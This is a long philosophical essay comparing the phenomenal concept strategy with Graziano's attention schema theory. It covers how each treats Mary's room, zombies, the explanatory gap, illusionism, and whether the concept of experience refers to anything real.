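John Perry's model starts from indexicals, words such as "I", "here" and "now" whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. A traveller who knows the entire railway timetable might know that her train leaves at noon without knowing that it is leaving now. She learns something by looking at the clock, even though the timetable omitted no fact about trains. Perry and several others suggest that "this", in "this pain", picks out a brain state in a similar way. The person attends to a state she is in, and "this" refers to that state, whatever it is. She can fail to realise that the state is a firing of C-fibres, just as the traveller can fail to realise that it is noon.

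In an example from Perry that Block quotes, Mary is still in her black-and-white room and uses "QR" as a name for the sensation of red, whose neurology she thinks she understands. After her release, she can think that QR is "this subjective character". If "this" is an indexical, her thought can be informative without QR having an extra property, just as noon can be now without having one.

A bare indexical gives the thinker very little information about her state beyond the fact that she is in it. Chalmers contrasts the thought "I am in this state now" with knowledge of what an experience is like, which he calls substantive. Someone who knows what pain is like can compare it with an itch or recall it a week later. The traveller learns nothing comparable about noon. Once she has seen the clock, she isn't puzzled about how noon could be now, whereas people who know which brain state accompanies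 pain still ask how that state could be pain.

Papineau also holds that part of a concept's purpose is to collect information about a thing on one occasion and make it available on the next. An indexical can't do this, because it refers to something different each time. Ball (2009) points out in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts* that even before Mary saw any colours, she could have used such an indexical to refer to whatever she was attending to in her own mind, so she does not acquire it by seeing red.

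### Quoting an experience

People can refer to a word by displaying it between quotation marks. In his 2002 book *Thinking about Consciousness*, Papineau proposed that they refer to experiences in a similar way, with concepts of the form "the experience: —". When someone thinks "this pain", the pain itself fills the blank. If the pain has gone, an imagined version takes its place. To have the concept, she must be able to focus on the experience when she has it and imagine it at other times.

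Block states a related view in a passage Ball quotes. Phenomenal concepts, he says, have "fundamental uses", in which a person uses a current experience to think about that very experience, and nobody can have such a concept without being able to relate it in some way to these uses. Balog develops the same idea under the name "the constitutional account". She argues that any neurons could carry your concept of water, provided they had the right causal and informational connections with water. But a current pain is literally part of the thought "this pain", and that is why the thought refers to pain.

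Such a thought uses an actual pain to present pain, rather than a physical or functional description, so it contains nothing that the thinker could match with what she knows about neurons. Thinking about C-fibres doesn't require her to be in pain. This is how two concepts could refer to the same state without the thinker being able to tell from the concepts that they do. The account also offers an answer to Black's objection, since no further property is needed to present the pain. It improves on the bare indexical too, because someone who thinks about a pain by having one has a good idea of what it is like.

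According to Balog, Levine objects that physical presence can't explain cognitive presence, because a thing can be part of a thought without the thinker being aware of it. Neurons, for example, are physically part of every thought, but we aren't aware of them when we think about the weather. Balog can reply that neurons don't normally determine what a thought refers to, and that there is something it is like to have a thought that contains a pain. The first point explains how the thought comes to be about pain, but only the second seems to explain why the thinker knows what pain is like. The second relies on the fact that pain feels like something, and Levine disputes whether a physicalist may rely on this fact.

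Papineau says his colleagues Tim Crane and Scott Sturgeon had long pressed a simpler objection on him, about absent experiences. Some time after her release, Mary could truly think, "I am not now having that experience, or imagining it." If thinking about the experience required having or imagining it, this thought would always be false. Balog's theory allows for such cases because it requires the experience to be present only when a person thinks about what she is feeling now. When a person thinks about past experiences, or other people's, she uses the concept indirectly, in a way that depends on these direct uses.

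### Two changes of mind

The quotational model also requires a general concept of experience, to direct the thought at the pain and not at the injured finger. Papineau came to think that this concept had no acceptable source. People might form it by noticing what particular experiences have in common, but then they would already have to be thinking about those experiences, which is what the model was meant to explain. They might instead take it from everyday psychology, which treats experiences as inner causes of behaviour, but then it would be contradictory to say that this pain has no effects, and that claim does not seem contradictory, though it may be false.

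He therefore dropped the idea that phenomenal concepts work like demonstratives (words such as "this" and "that") and modelled them on perceptual concepts. When you look closely at a bird, your brain stores a sensory template, a pattern that becomes active again when you see or imagine the bird. Your brain attaches information about the bird to this template, and the kind of information shows what the template represents. You are thinking of one particular bird if you expect it to be missing a claw the next time you see it, but of the species if you expect only that the next one will eat seeds.

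Papineau argues that the same template can also be used to think about the *experience* of seeing the bird. When you use it this way, you expect the experience to stop when you close your eyes and to go fuzzy when you are tired. "This pain" would work in a similar way, although he leaves open whether pain is a form of perception. A template that pain activates would collect information about the pain itself, such as that it eases when you lie down.

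This model keeps what was attractive about quotation, since a person still uses an experience, or an imagined version of it, to think about that experience. The two uses of the template are also so closely linked that nobody, including Mary, could acquire the phenomenal concept of red from a book. People are not born with the template for red and have to see something red to acquire it. To explain how Mary can think about the experience without having it, Papineau suggests that she also creates a non-sensory file and copies the information into it.

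Papineau accepts a drawback of this change, which is that the feel of an experience plays no essential part in how we refer to it. The template refers to the experience because its job is to gather information, and words in some inner language could do that job and refer equally well. Balog lists him as an ally in defending the constitutional account but disagrees with him here, because she thinks the presence of the experience fixes the reference. His version looks easier to explain physically, since templates and information are already familiar in brain science. It is harder to see how it explains our impression that thinking about pain puts us in touch with what pain is like. He can say that the feeling happens to accompany an active template, but a system that used words for the same purpose would refer to pain without any such impression.

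Carruthers moved towards demonstratives as Papineau was moving away from them. Following the philosopher Jesse Prinz, he now holds that the relevant concepts are "acquaintance-based indexicals". Acquaintance, in his sense, is an ordinary process in which the brain broadcasts detailed perceptual information, not yet sorted by any concept, to the systems that make judgements and reports. It requires no mysterious direct grasp of one's own mind. Someone relies on it when she looks at a paint sample and thinks, "This is the colour for the living room." She relies on the same acquaintance when she thinks, "This is what it is like to see red," but she also tacitly uses the concept of experience, so "this" refers to her perceptual state and not to the colour on the wall.

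This account deals with Mary's first glimpse of colour, because she can point at something she has never met before. It also gives her more than a bare indexical would, since the state she points at comes with all its perceptual detail. But Papineau's question about the concept of experience also applies here. If Carruthers takes that concept from everyday psychology, "this" is conceptually tied to the causes of behaviour and loses the isolation that his explanation of why zombies are conceivable depends on. He could perhaps reply that the tacit concept only helps to direct the thought, without becoming part of what the person thinks.

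### Borrowing the concept from other people

On most of these models, a person cannot have a phenomenal concept without having had the experience, or at least not normally. Ball argues that supporters need this claim to explain why Mary cannot think certain thoughts in her room, and he builds it into his definition of a phenomenal concept. He limits the definition to what is normal for human beings to allow for exceptions, such as someone who acquires the concept through brain surgery. He then argues that no concept meets the definition. Michael Tye reached the same conclusion, after recommending phenomenal concepts to physicalists in *A Theory of Phenomenal Concepts* (2003).

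Ball bases his argument on an example by the philosopher Tyler Burge. A man tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis affects only the joints. The man accepts that he was wrong *about arthritis* and doesn't protest that he was using the word in his own sense, so he must have had the concept of arthritis even while he was confused about it. Burge concludes that people can have a concept partly because they belong to a community that uses it and they defer to others about its correct use. Philosophers call this view social externalism.

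According to Ball, Mary can have the concept of an experience of red in the same way. She talks to people outside her room, accepts their corrections, and shares their belief that ripe tomatoes cause experiences of red. He gives three reasons for thinking that her concept is the same as theirs. After her release, she can truly say that she used to wonder what it is like to see red and now knows, which would make no sense if the wondering and the knowing involved different concepts. If people with normal sight had a second, phenomenal concept of red besides the one they share with Mary, they should notice two sets of thoughts about red, and they don't. And if she gained a new concept on leaving, she would also gain countless trivial new beliefs, such as that what it is like to see red is not a number, and it seems absurd to say that she discovers this.

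Carruthers replies to Tye that the concepts that produce the puzzle are private. People discuss consciousness in public words, but he regards such talk as inviting each person to attend to her own experience. When she does so and thinks "this", she need not defer to anybody. Ball had already argued that anyone who can express a concept with "this" could introduce a word for it, such as "red-p", and that others could learn the word and defer to its inventor. Their borrowed word would refer to the right experience, but it is less clear that they would think of the experience as the inventor does. Burge's doctor and patient also think of arthritis very differently, but Burge counts them as sharing a concept, so whether the borrowers share the inventor's concept depends largely on how finely one distinguishes concepts.

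By one common test, two concepts are different if a rational person can wonder whether they refer to the same thing. In Papineau's version of the story, Mary sees a piece of coloured paper without being told its colour. Later she can think "I am not now having *that* experience". She can't be using any of her old concepts, since she doesn't know which of them applies. Ball discusses a similar case, Martine Nida-Rümelin's Marianna, who sees unlabelled splashes of paint and asks whether this is what it's like to see red. Ball agrees that Mary could not ask this question while still in her room. By the common test, then, both women gain a new concept from the experience, even if other people could afterwards borrow it from them.

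A supporter might therefore say that Mary can borrow phenomenal concepts in her room but cannot fully possess them. Ball credits this suggestion to Chalmers and an anonymous referee, and he replies with the case of Lonely Mary, who has never belonged to a community and has worked out all her science alone. She introduces a concept for what it is like to be in brain state R, a state she has never been in. She can't be borrowing the concept, because nobody else uses it.

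The example shows that someone can acquire a concept of an experience she has never had without deferring to others. But Lonely Mary defines her concept in terms of R, so she knows from the start which brain state goes with it. Her concept is therefore not the kind that the phenomenal concept strategy concerns, which has no such connection to neuroscience.

Torin Alter uses the idea of full possession to defend the phenomenal concept strategy. In *Social Externalism and the Knowledge Argument*, he argues that the strategy needs only minor changes even if social externalism holds for concepts of colour experience. According to Ball, in *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery*, Alter relies on the notion of mastering a concept, and Ball thinks no appeal to mastery is likely to succeed.

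Ball's 2009 paper raises a serious difficulty for any appeal to partial grasp. Burge's patient only partially grasps the concept of arthritis but can still learn facts about it from his doctor. If Mary differs from ordinary people only in partially grasping a concept, a reliable friend should likewise be able to tell her what it is like to see red. Supporters must explain why such testimony fails for this concept in particular, and the quotation and sensory-template models are attempts to do that. Ball faces the same question, since he thinks Mary already has the concept everybody else has. He mentions several answers physicalists could give without phenomenal concepts, but doesn't choose among them: that she learns nothing when she leaves the room, that she gains a skill, that she becomes acquainted with the experience, or that she gains indexical knowledge.

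## Mary, zombies and the explanatory gap under each account

When Mary leaves her room and sees a ripe tomato, her colour system enters a state it has never been in before, and she has a thought she could not have had in the room. The phenomenal concept strategy and attention schema theory both treat these as physical changes in her brain, but they differ over why the changes seem to reveal something that physical science leaves out.

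### What Mary gains

Suppose Mary's textbooks use the name R for the brain state people enter when they see ripe tomatoes. In her room she can already think, "People who look at ripe tomatoes are in R." Once she has seen a tomato, she can use her own experience to think, "People who look at ripe tomatoes are in *this*." According to the phenomenal concept strategy, "this" refers to R, so the same physical fact makes both thoughts true. The second thought is about other people, as Jackson's argument requires. Carruthers and Veillet accept that Mary learns new facts, if this means that she acquires new true thoughts, but they deny that these thoughts must concern anything beyond the physical facts she already knew.

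Mary could not have worked out the second thought from the first, because the second uses a concept that is isolated from all her physical concepts. Carruthers and Veillet think this isolation also explains why she could not acquire the concept by studying. I doubt that isolation is enough, since a person might be born with an isolated concept. A supporter also needs something like Papineau's model, in which the concept reuses a sensory template that only an experience of red can create. On that combined account, Mary does learn something, but it is a mistake to conclude that she learns a non-physical fact.

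Graziano designed attention schema theory to answer other questions, so one has to work out its answer about Mary from its parts. *The attention schema theory* calls the model of the self S, the attention schema A and the visual model V. When Mary attends to a tomato on her monitor, her brain binds S and A to a V that represents something round and grey. She can therefore claim to experience grey, and this experience should seem as ethereal to her as other people's experiences seem to them. When she sees a real tomato, S and A stay much the same, but V contains red.

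Mary's studies could not have put red into V, because her knowledge of wavelengths and cones belongs to higher cognition, which has little control over the visual system's models. When she sees red, her higher cognition receives information in a form it has never had before. Graziano thinks people also model each other's attention, so on his account she can now represent someone else as aware of red too.

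Blindsight helps to separate what V and A contribute. If Mary left her room with blindsight, she might correctly guess that the tomato was red while insisting that she could not see it, but she would not say that she now knew what red was like. On Graziano's theory, her brain needs the schema in order to describe the new colour information as part of an experience.

Under attention schema theory, the belief that Mary learns something is partly true. Her brain acquires new colour information, but she has not discovered a non-physical quality. One difficulty is that the schema, which is supposed to explain why experience seems non-physical, hardly changes when she leaves her room. Inside the room, she could already have wondered how her experience of grey could be physical. Jackson's argument depends on what is new to her outside, and that comes from the colour model rather than the schema.

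### Red, green and the compressed spectrum

The same difficulty arises when anyone looks from a tomato to a lettuce. The schema stays the same while the visual model changes from red to green. The schema can explain why the person claims to be aware of both colours, but not why being aware of red differs from being aware of green. Graziano accepts this limit, so any explanation of the difference has to come from his account of colour.

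Graziano describes the brain as compressing the spectrum of light from a tomato into a few numbers, such as those for hue, saturation and brightness, which give the colour's position in a low-dimensional space. This space captures how red is more like orange than like green. Compression could also explain why red seems simple and impossible to describe. Higher cognition receives the position but no record of the spectrum or of how the brain processed it, so Bob can tell red from green without being able to say what the difference is. If his brain binds this information to the attention schema, he should claim to have an ethereal grasp of something simple and indescribable. That claim is much closer to what Jackson and Levine had in mind than anything the schema provides alone.

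But Mary could have learned all about this colour space in her room. She would have known exactly where red lies in relation to orange and green, yet it seems she still would not have known what red looks like. Graziano could reply that knowing about a position in the space is different from having a visual system that represents something as being there, and that this difference is all she notices when she leaves. This reply is reasonable, but like the phenomenal concept strategy, it explains her discovery by two ways of representing the same thing, and the schema plays little part in the explanation.

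The phenomenal concept strategy does not explain specific qualities either. On the quotational model, a thought about red contains a different state from a thought about green. This explains how a person can think about each, but not why R feels like *this* rather than the way green feels. A supporter will say that R simply is that feeling, that an identity needs no deeper explanation, and that we keep asking for one because of our concepts. Graziano will say that he has to explain only what people believe and claim about red. Neither reply is likely to satisfy anyone who asks, as Levine did, why a particular physical state should have a particular feel.

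### Taking experience away from a body

A person describes a zombie using the same physical and functional concepts she would use to describe herself. If phenomenal concepts are isolated from these, as Carruthers and Veillet hold, she can add "but it lacks *this*" without contradicting herself. She can also describe an invert that has *that* experience where she has *this* one. On the phenomenal concept strategy, zombies and inverts are therefore conceivable but not possible.

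How much this explains depends on what "conceivable" means. Chalmers calls a situation negatively conceivable if nobody can rule it out by reasoning alone, and positively conceivable if someone can clearly and distinctly imagine it. Isolation directly explains why zombies are negatively conceivable, but it is less clear that it explains positive conceivability, which Chalmers regards as the standard notion. A supporter might say we imagine a zombie by picturing a body from the outside without applying any phenomenal concept to it. But this may only be failing to imagine experience, which is different from imagining that there is none.

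Attention schema theory suggests another reason why zombies seem possible, which is that the brain represents the body and awareness separately. Its model of the self contains information about the body but none about awareness, which the attention schema represents as something with no physical parts. A person who thinks with these models can leave out the schema's contribution and keep the rest. She is then thinking of a body that sees, moves and talks without anyone inside being aware of anything.

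On this account, the belief that a zombie would lack something we have is false. A physical duplicate of Bob would have the same attention and the same schema, and would make the same claims. If "experience" refers to the ethereal thing that the schema depicts, neither Bob nor his duplicate has it. If it refers to the attention that the schema depicts inaccurately, they both have it.

Inverts are harder for the theory to explain. One can think of a zombie by leaving out the schema, but to think of an invert one has to keep awareness and swap red and green. The schema is the same for both colours, so it does not explain why the swap seems possible. Graziano would again have to rely on the colour model, but if phenomenal concepts are isolated, their isolation explains zombies and inverts in the same way.

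### What physical explanations seem to leave out

Chalmers thinks the explanatory gap depends partly on our inability to deduce truths about experience from physical truths, but even more on the conceivability of zombies. If we can conceive of a world physically identical to ours but without consciousness, explaining consciousness seems to require something beyond the physical facts. An account that explains why zombies are conceivable therefore explains much of the gap.

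Carruthers and Veillet complete the explanation by appealing to isolation again. An explanation of pain in terms of C-fibres uses only physical concepts, but the person wants an explanation of *this* feeling, so it will seem incomplete however much neuroscience it includes. On their view, people rightly think they cannot reason from facts about the brain to the feeling, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the explanation has left out part of the world.

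Graziano attributes the explanatory gap to a mismatch between neuroscience and the brain's description of itself. He compares the attention schema to a picture of a house that someone has photocopied until it is almost unrecognizable. Anyone who took the picture literally would look for a flat, smudged house three inches tall, and nothing they knew about real houses would explain how it could exist. He thinks researchers make the same mistake when they ask how neurons produce an intangible essence of experience. In his view, they should ask what the brain is representing and how it came to represent it so badly. If he is right, explaining attention and the schema leaves nothing out, so a physical explanation need not omit experience.

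Graziano also suggests a historical reason for the interest in this essence. During the twentieth century, computers began to do more and more of what people had counted as consciousness, such as processing sensory input, remembering and making decisions. He thinks this made people uneasy and encouraged scholars to look for something special about the mind that no computer could have. This might help explain why research turned towards felt experience when it did, but the intuition is much older. Leibniz argued in 1714 that someone walking around inside an enlarged thinking machine would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing that explained a perception.

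### Why experience does not seem able to be an illusion

People who believe that they have experiences usually find it hard even to suppose that they might be wrong. Kammerer's *Can you believe it?* calls the problem of explaining this the illusion meta-problem. Illusionists have to explain both why we believe that we have experiences and why illusionism seems absurd to so many people. Kammerer thinks that an illusionist who could do this could answer the charge that the view is crazy, because illusionism would then predict that people find it implausible.

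Ordinary illusions don't have this feature. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who measures them can accept that they are equal, even though they still look unequal. Kammerer argues that the strength of our belief in experience does not explain this difference. He is extremely confident that he has two hands, but he can easily imagine that he has none and is dreaming or hallucinating. But when he tries to imagine that he only seems to have a visual experience of a friend's red dress, seeming to have it appears to be enough for really having it, and he can no longer tell what the illusion would be.

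In his 2013 book, Graziano compared resistance to his theory with resistance to Newton's discovery that white light is a mixture of colours. People found this hard to believe because the visual system represents white as pure and simple. Kammerer replies that they could still understand Newton's claim that white light was not as it looked. An anonymous reviewer suggested to Kammerer that the belief in experience may have become so basic to our thinking about the mind that we cannot specify how it could be false, as people once could not specify how space could fail to be Euclidean. But even without an alternative geometry, Kant was able to suggest that Euclidean space belonged only to the way things appear to us. According to Kammerer, we have trouble with illusionism even when it is stated this vaguely.

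I think Kammerer is right that Graziano's comparison falls short. Graziano's later example of the girl whose brain models her as a puppy does not help much. It explains why she would keep believing she was a puppy despite good arguments against it, but she could presumably still wonder whether she was dreaming. Graziano replied to Kammerer by comparing touch and taste, but that comparison concerns why experience seems non-physical, and things that seem non-physical can still seem as if they might be illusions. For example, most people can easily suppose that a ghost they have seen was not there.

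Kammerer also considers the philosopher Derk Pereboom, who argues that introspection might represent our experiences as having qualities they lack. To make this easier to accept, Pereboom describes a blindfolded student at a fraternity initiation who is told that a razor is about to cut his throat. When someone puts an icicle against his throat, he thinks for a moment that he is in pain, and then realizes that he feels only cold. This seems to be an ordinary case of mistaken introspection.

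Kammerer replies by distinguishing a mistaken judgement from a false appearance. A person who expects a white table to be yellow may carelessly judge that it is yellow even though it looks white to her. If she is wearing tinted lenses, the table may actually look yellow. We can easily believe that the student misjudged a feeling of cold. But illusionism requires a false appearance, so we have to suppose that everything seemed to him exactly as it would if he were in pain, and would have kept seeming that way if he had paid closer attention. Most people would then say that he really was in pain, if only briefly.

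Pereboom also suggests that we resist illusionism because we cannot independently check introspection, whereas we can check the Müller-Lyer lines with a ruler. Kammerer asks us to imagine that a physical theory predicts a new kind of particle, detectable only with a cube of gold so large that it uses up all the gold on Earth. Physicists could build only one detector and would have nothing to check it against, but they would still find it easy to suppose that it was faulty. Levine objected in conversation that physicists know how detectors in general go wrong, whereas nobody knows how introspection works. Kammerer therefore imagines that visiting aliens leave behind a detector that nobody on Earth understands, for entities that may not even be physical. Researchers who relied on it could still worry that it was inaccurate. These examples seem to me to show that having no independent check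 on a detector, and not knowing how it works, is not enough to make error unthinkable.

### A naive theory of appearances

In *The illusion of conscious experience*, Kammerer proposes his own solution, which is that people understand themselves and others through an innate theory of mind that works automatically and whose principles they cannot inspect. The concept "experience of red" combines a concept of the colour red with a general concept of experience, and the innate theory determines what the general concept means. According to this theory, things appear to us because they put us into certain passive inner states, which are our experiences. What appears to a person depends on what her inner state resembles. For example, Julie has an experience of a red rose if she is in the state that, of all the states she could be in, most resembles a red rose. She can be in this state when no rose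 is there, so the theory allows for illusory roses.

It does not allow for illusory experiences. If E(X) stands for the inner state that most resembles X, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. X appears to Julie exactly when she is in E(X).
2. An experience of a rose, E(rose), therefore appears to her exactly when she is in E(E(rose)).
3. Nothing resembles E(rose) more than E(rose) itself, so E(E(rose)) is the same state as E(rose).
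4. Therefore E(rose) appears to her exactly when she is in E(rose).

Anyone who thinks in these terms will find it contradictory that Julie could seem to have an experience without having it, and will think that she could not have one without its appearing to her. Kammerer believes the naive theory is false and nobody is ever in the kind of state it describes. To say this without contradiction, he uses a different concept of appearance, in which something appears to be the case if we are momentarily disposed to believe it and our other beliefs cannot remove that disposition. In this sense, it can appear to us that we have experiences that we do not have. His claim is still hard to believe, but it no longer seems incoherent.

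Kammerer presents this as an explanation of how the intuition could arise, and says he has not provided evidence that people have this theory of mind. He does point out that philosophers since Aristotle have held that perceptions resemble their objects, and that our naive ideas about physics also contain basic errors. The third step seems to me the most doubtful, because a portrait resembles itself more than it resembles anything else, but nobody concludes that it is a portrait of itself. Kammerer's explanation requires that people, in their naive theory, treat experiences differently from pictures, and only psychological research could show whether they do.

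Attention schema theory would need an addition of this kind. Graziano could say that the schema depicts awareness as a direct grasp of its object, with no intermediate steps where an error could occur. But the schema presumably depicts our awareness of apples in the same way, and we can easily imagine hallucinating an apple. He would have to explain why awareness of our own awareness seems different.

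The quotational model of phenomenal concepts offers a simpler explanation. If a current experience of red is part of the thought "this experience", nobody can have the thought without the experience. Someone who tries to think that *this* experience is only an appearance has to use the experience to deny it. Kammerer grants that such views, including Loar's and Balog's, naturally explain why illusionism is so hard to believe. He adds that they do so by accepting that there really is no difference between appearance and reality for experience, so an illusionist cannot use them.

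I am not sure this last point is right. Quotation guarantees that some state is present in the thought, but not that the state has the felt qualities people attribute to it. An illusionist could accept that the thought contains a brain state and still say that introspection misdescribes it. The quotational model rules out illusionism only if the state in the thought is already an experience, and realists and illusionists disagree about whether it is.

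Other versions of the phenomenal concept strategy cannot explain the intuition in this way. If phenomenal concepts only let us recognize experiences, we could presumably make mistakes, as we can when recognizing a cactus. Kammerer notes that realists who think of introspection as a kind of detection must explain, as illusionists must, why it seems impossible for the detector to be wrong.

The table gives the source of each intuition under the two accounts and says whether the resulting belief is true.

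| Intuition | Phenomenal concept strategy | Attention schema theory |
|---|---|---|
| Mary learns something | She gains a new concept of a fact she knew. True. | Her brain binds a new colour model to much the same schema. True of the colour information, false of any non-physical quality. |
| Zombies are conceivable | Physical concepts do not imply phenomenal ones. True, but zombies are impossible. | People can think of a body and leave out the schema's contribution. False that a zombie would lack something we have. |
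| Physical explanation leaves experience out | Physical explanations never imply that a phenomenal concept applies. True of our reasoning, false of the world. | Neuroscience does not match the schema's simplified picture. False. |
| Experience cannot be a mere appearance | On the quotational model, the thought contains the experience. True of a current experience. | The schema does not explain this alone, though a naive theory of mind like Kammerer's might. False if experience is an illusion. |

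## Whether our idea of experience refers to anything real

People once classed whales as fish. When they learned that whales are mammals, they did not conclude that there had never been any whales. People also believed in witches, who were supposed to harm their neighbours with powers from the devil. When they gave up that belief, they concluded that there had never been any witches, although the women they had accused were real. Both descriptions were false, but only "whale" referred to anything real.

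If attention schema theory is right, people describe their own experience falsely. Whether experience exists then depends partly on whether the word "experience" still refers to something real, as "whale" did when people thought whales were fish, or refers to nothing, as "witch" did when people believed in women with magical powers.

Philosophers have two main accounts of how a word or a representation in the brain comes to be about a particular thing. On a descriptive theory, it refers to whatever fits the associated description, or at least the important parts of it. On a causal theory, it refers to whatever stands in the right causal relation to its use, even if people describe that thing badly. Kripke developed a causal theory for names, which speakers pass on to one another. The natural causal theory for a model in the brain is that the model refers to whatever it tracks, meaning whatever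 it reliably changes with.

Neither the descriptive nor the causal theory of reference explains both examples on its own. A descriptive theory has to treat being a fish as an unimportant part of what people believed about whales, and a causal theory has to explain why "witch" did not refer to the women who were accused. The reason is probably that people called someone a witch in order to say she had magical powers, whereas sailors had many reasons to talk about whales that did not depend on whales being fish.

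### What the attention schema is about

If a concept refers only to what fits its description, as descriptive theories of reference hold, then attention schema theory seems to imply that experience does not exist. The schema depicts something ethereal that takes hold of apples and thoughts, and nothing in the brain fits that description.

This conclusion doesn't follow as easily as it seems to. Graziano replied to Kammerer that the schema contains no information about physical substance. A description that leaves out neurons can still be true of something made of neurons. The schema also describes something inside a person that takes hold of things, which is roughly true of attention. So attention might fit the schema's description well enough, and people might go wrong only when they conclude that their experience is not physical.

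In *Not Disillusioned*, Frankish (2016) replies to Graziano with a similar distinction between two meanings of "illusion". The first is introspection's distorted picture of the brain's activity, though this picture may be useful and carry real information. The second is the mistaken judgement that we are acquainted with an inner world of felt qualities. He accepts that "caricature" may be a better word for the picture but keeps "illusion" for the judgement, and so calls phenomenal consciousness "a theoretical illusion built on an introspective caricature".

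A causal theory gives a more direct answer, and Graziano argues along these lines in his 2024 paper. He imagines scientists trying to find out what Bob's arm schema is a model of. With his eyes closed, Bob describes an appendage about a metre long, with a joint in the middle and little sticks at the end, which is sometimes at his side and sometimes in the air. One scientist finds that this description matches Bob's right arm and changes as the arm moves. A sceptical colleague objects that Bob cannot report his muscles or blood vessels, and that he might still describe the appendage after an amputation. A third scholar suggests that Bob has an invisible ghost arm, which usually moves with the physical arm and remains if the physical arm is amputated.

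Graziano sides with the first scientist, because a model need not match its object perfectly. He then proposes three tests for whatever lies behind people's reports of experience. It must be able to affect neurons, roughly resemble what people describe, and change when their reports change. He thinks attention passes all three. The second test fits a descriptive theory of reference and the third fits a causal one, so his case does not depend entirely on either theory.

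Other processes besides attention might also pass. The broadcasting of information described by global workspace theory also accompanies reports of experience. The degree to which the brain combines information into a whole, which integrated information theory identifies with consciousness, may do so too. Graziano accepts this and compares the three to parts of an elephant. He suggests that the brain's model depicts all the deep, selective processing in the cortex, just as a photograph of an elephant shows its trunk, body and tail. If so, tracking gives "experience" a real referent, but a broader and vaguer one than attention.

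Graziano also considers the possibility that the model depicts nothing real, as with witches, and that people might have picked it up from their culture. He thinks this unlikely, because evolution would not have made brains waste energy modelling things that do not exist, and because nearly everyone seems to have the model. But a belief can be widespread without being about anything real, and an illusion can be useful. Frankish cites Nicholas Humphrey's proposal that the impression of a magical inner life evolved because it gives creatures a new interest in their own existence. Graziano has a better, more specific argument that a brain which controls its attention would benefit from a model of that attention.

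### The photograph and the house

Chalmers asked whether awareness, in attention schema theory, is the attention schema itself or an abstraction to which the schema refers. Graziano replied in 2019 that the theory does not easily settle this. He regards it as an engineering theory of how a machine comes to claim that it is conscious, and he doubts that Chalmers's question has a meaningful answer within the theory.

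In another paper from the same year, Graziano and colleagues used two terms to avoid the ambiguity. "I-consciousness" is the selection, strengthening and processing of information in the brain, and it exists. "M-consciousness" is the mysterious extra essence that people believe they have, and it does not exist as such. They compared m-consciousness to the simplified city that a map depicts. No real city is flat or made of coloured lines, but the map is still useful for finding the way.

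The 2024 paper makes the same point about reference with the example of a much-copied photograph of a house. Graziano stresses that there was a real building in front of the camera. This is why he has preferred "caricature" to "illusion" since at least 2016. A caricature distorts a real subject and can be useful, but when people hear that consciousness is an illusion, he says, they tend to think the picture is a fake and there is no house.

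Graziano still refuses to say where consciousness is in the chain that runs from attention through the schema to speech. He compares the question to asking which part of a car contains its "drive-around essence". But Chalmers's question does not assume that there is an essence. It can also be asked about the photograph. The print corresponds to the schema, the building to attention, and the small smudged house that would exist if the picture were literally accurate to the ethereal experience people believe in. On Graziano's account, the schema and attention exist and the ethereal experience does not. It remains unclear whether people who say they are aware of an apple are talking about the schema, attention or the ethereal experience.

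The comparison with the arm suggests that people who talk about their experience are talking about attention, since "my arm" refers to an arm and not to an arm schema. But this conflicts with how Graziano's group described its own experiments, in which spots drew people's attention although they reported seeing nothing. The group called this attention without awareness. If awareness is attention, that description contradicts itself. The participants would have been aware of the spots without knowing it, and asking people what they saw would be a poor way to measure awareness.

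If awareness is instead the schema, the participants were right to say that they had not been aware of the spot. But then someone who says "I am aware of the apple" is talking about a model in her brain rather than the attention it tracks. As a compromise, awareness could be attention that the brain is also modelling. This fits the way the experimenters use the word, though the fact that the schema tracks attention does not by itself suggest this definition. Until Graziano chooses among these answers, his theory explains why people claim to be aware but does not settle whether their claims are true.

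### A concept with no description in it

The phenomenal concept strategy was meant to leave less room for this kind of doubt. As Byrne explains in *Do Phenomenal Concepts Misrepresent*, its supporters hold that a phenomenal concept, unlike the concept of water, has almost no content beyond its referent. If the concept "this pain" contains no description of pain, nothing in it could turn out to be false.

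In *Illusionism's discontent*, Balog uses this idea to defend realism about experience against Frankish. Frankish argued that when something resists physical explanation, or appears only from one point of view, the simplest hypothesis is that it is an illusion. Balog replies that phenomenal concepts already explain the resistance. On her constitutional account, a thought about a current pain contains the pain, which gives the thinker a real grasp of what pain is like. The thinker gets this grasp by being in the state rather than by analysing it into components, so it doesn't reveal whether the state is physical.

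Balog thinks we have stronger reasons to believe in felt qualities than to be physicalists, and says she would give up physicalism if felt qualities were incompatible with it.

She also asks how an illusionist can explain what phenomenal concepts mean. If these concepts refer to felt qualities that nothing has ever had, it seems a miracle that people formed so many of them, in such detail. If they refer to no qualities at all, they are meaningless, or "mental junk". Phenomenal concepts also seem too simple to have been assembled from other concepts, so an illusionist cannot treat them like the concept of a unicorn, which people could assemble from concepts of real things such as horses and horns.

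In *The Abolition of Phenomena*, Balog (2023) makes the stronger claim that anyone who has phenomenal concepts can see that illusionism is false. She says that an illusionist speaking in the first person has to claim "I am aware of q but q doesn't exist", where q is the speaker's current experience, and that saying "what appears to be q" instead does not help, because the appearance of an experience is already an experience. When scientists gave up phlogiston, the substance that burning things were once thought to release, they could explain how real appearances had misled people. Balog thinks no such explanation is available when the concept being given up is the concept of an appearance.

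She has no quarrel with weak illusionism, because it accepts that there is something it is like to have an experience.

### Pain and ectoplasm

Frankish replies that our beliefs about experience do attribute special properties to it. If "this pain" meant only "this something that I can introspect", the concept could hardly be false of anything, but it would not make pain seem non-physical either, because a bare something might as easily be physical as not. People resist the idea that pain is physical because they take pain to be a feel. If the concept presents pain as a feel, a physicalist must either explain how a feel can be physical or accept that the concept misrepresents pain. In *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, James Tartaglia similarly holds that we conceive of phenomenal properties as directly opposed to physical ones, so there is no stable position between giving up physicalism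 and giving up consciousness as ordinarily conceived.

Frankish suggests that a phenomenal concept may have two parts. One is an ability to recognize a certain kind of sensory state. The other is a general theory that such states have simple, intrinsic qualities which their owner knows directly. He compares someone who uses such a concept to a believer at a séance who says "that kind of ectoplasm", meaning the substance that spirits supposedly produce through a medium. The believer is looking at something other than ectoplasm, perhaps a piece of muslin.

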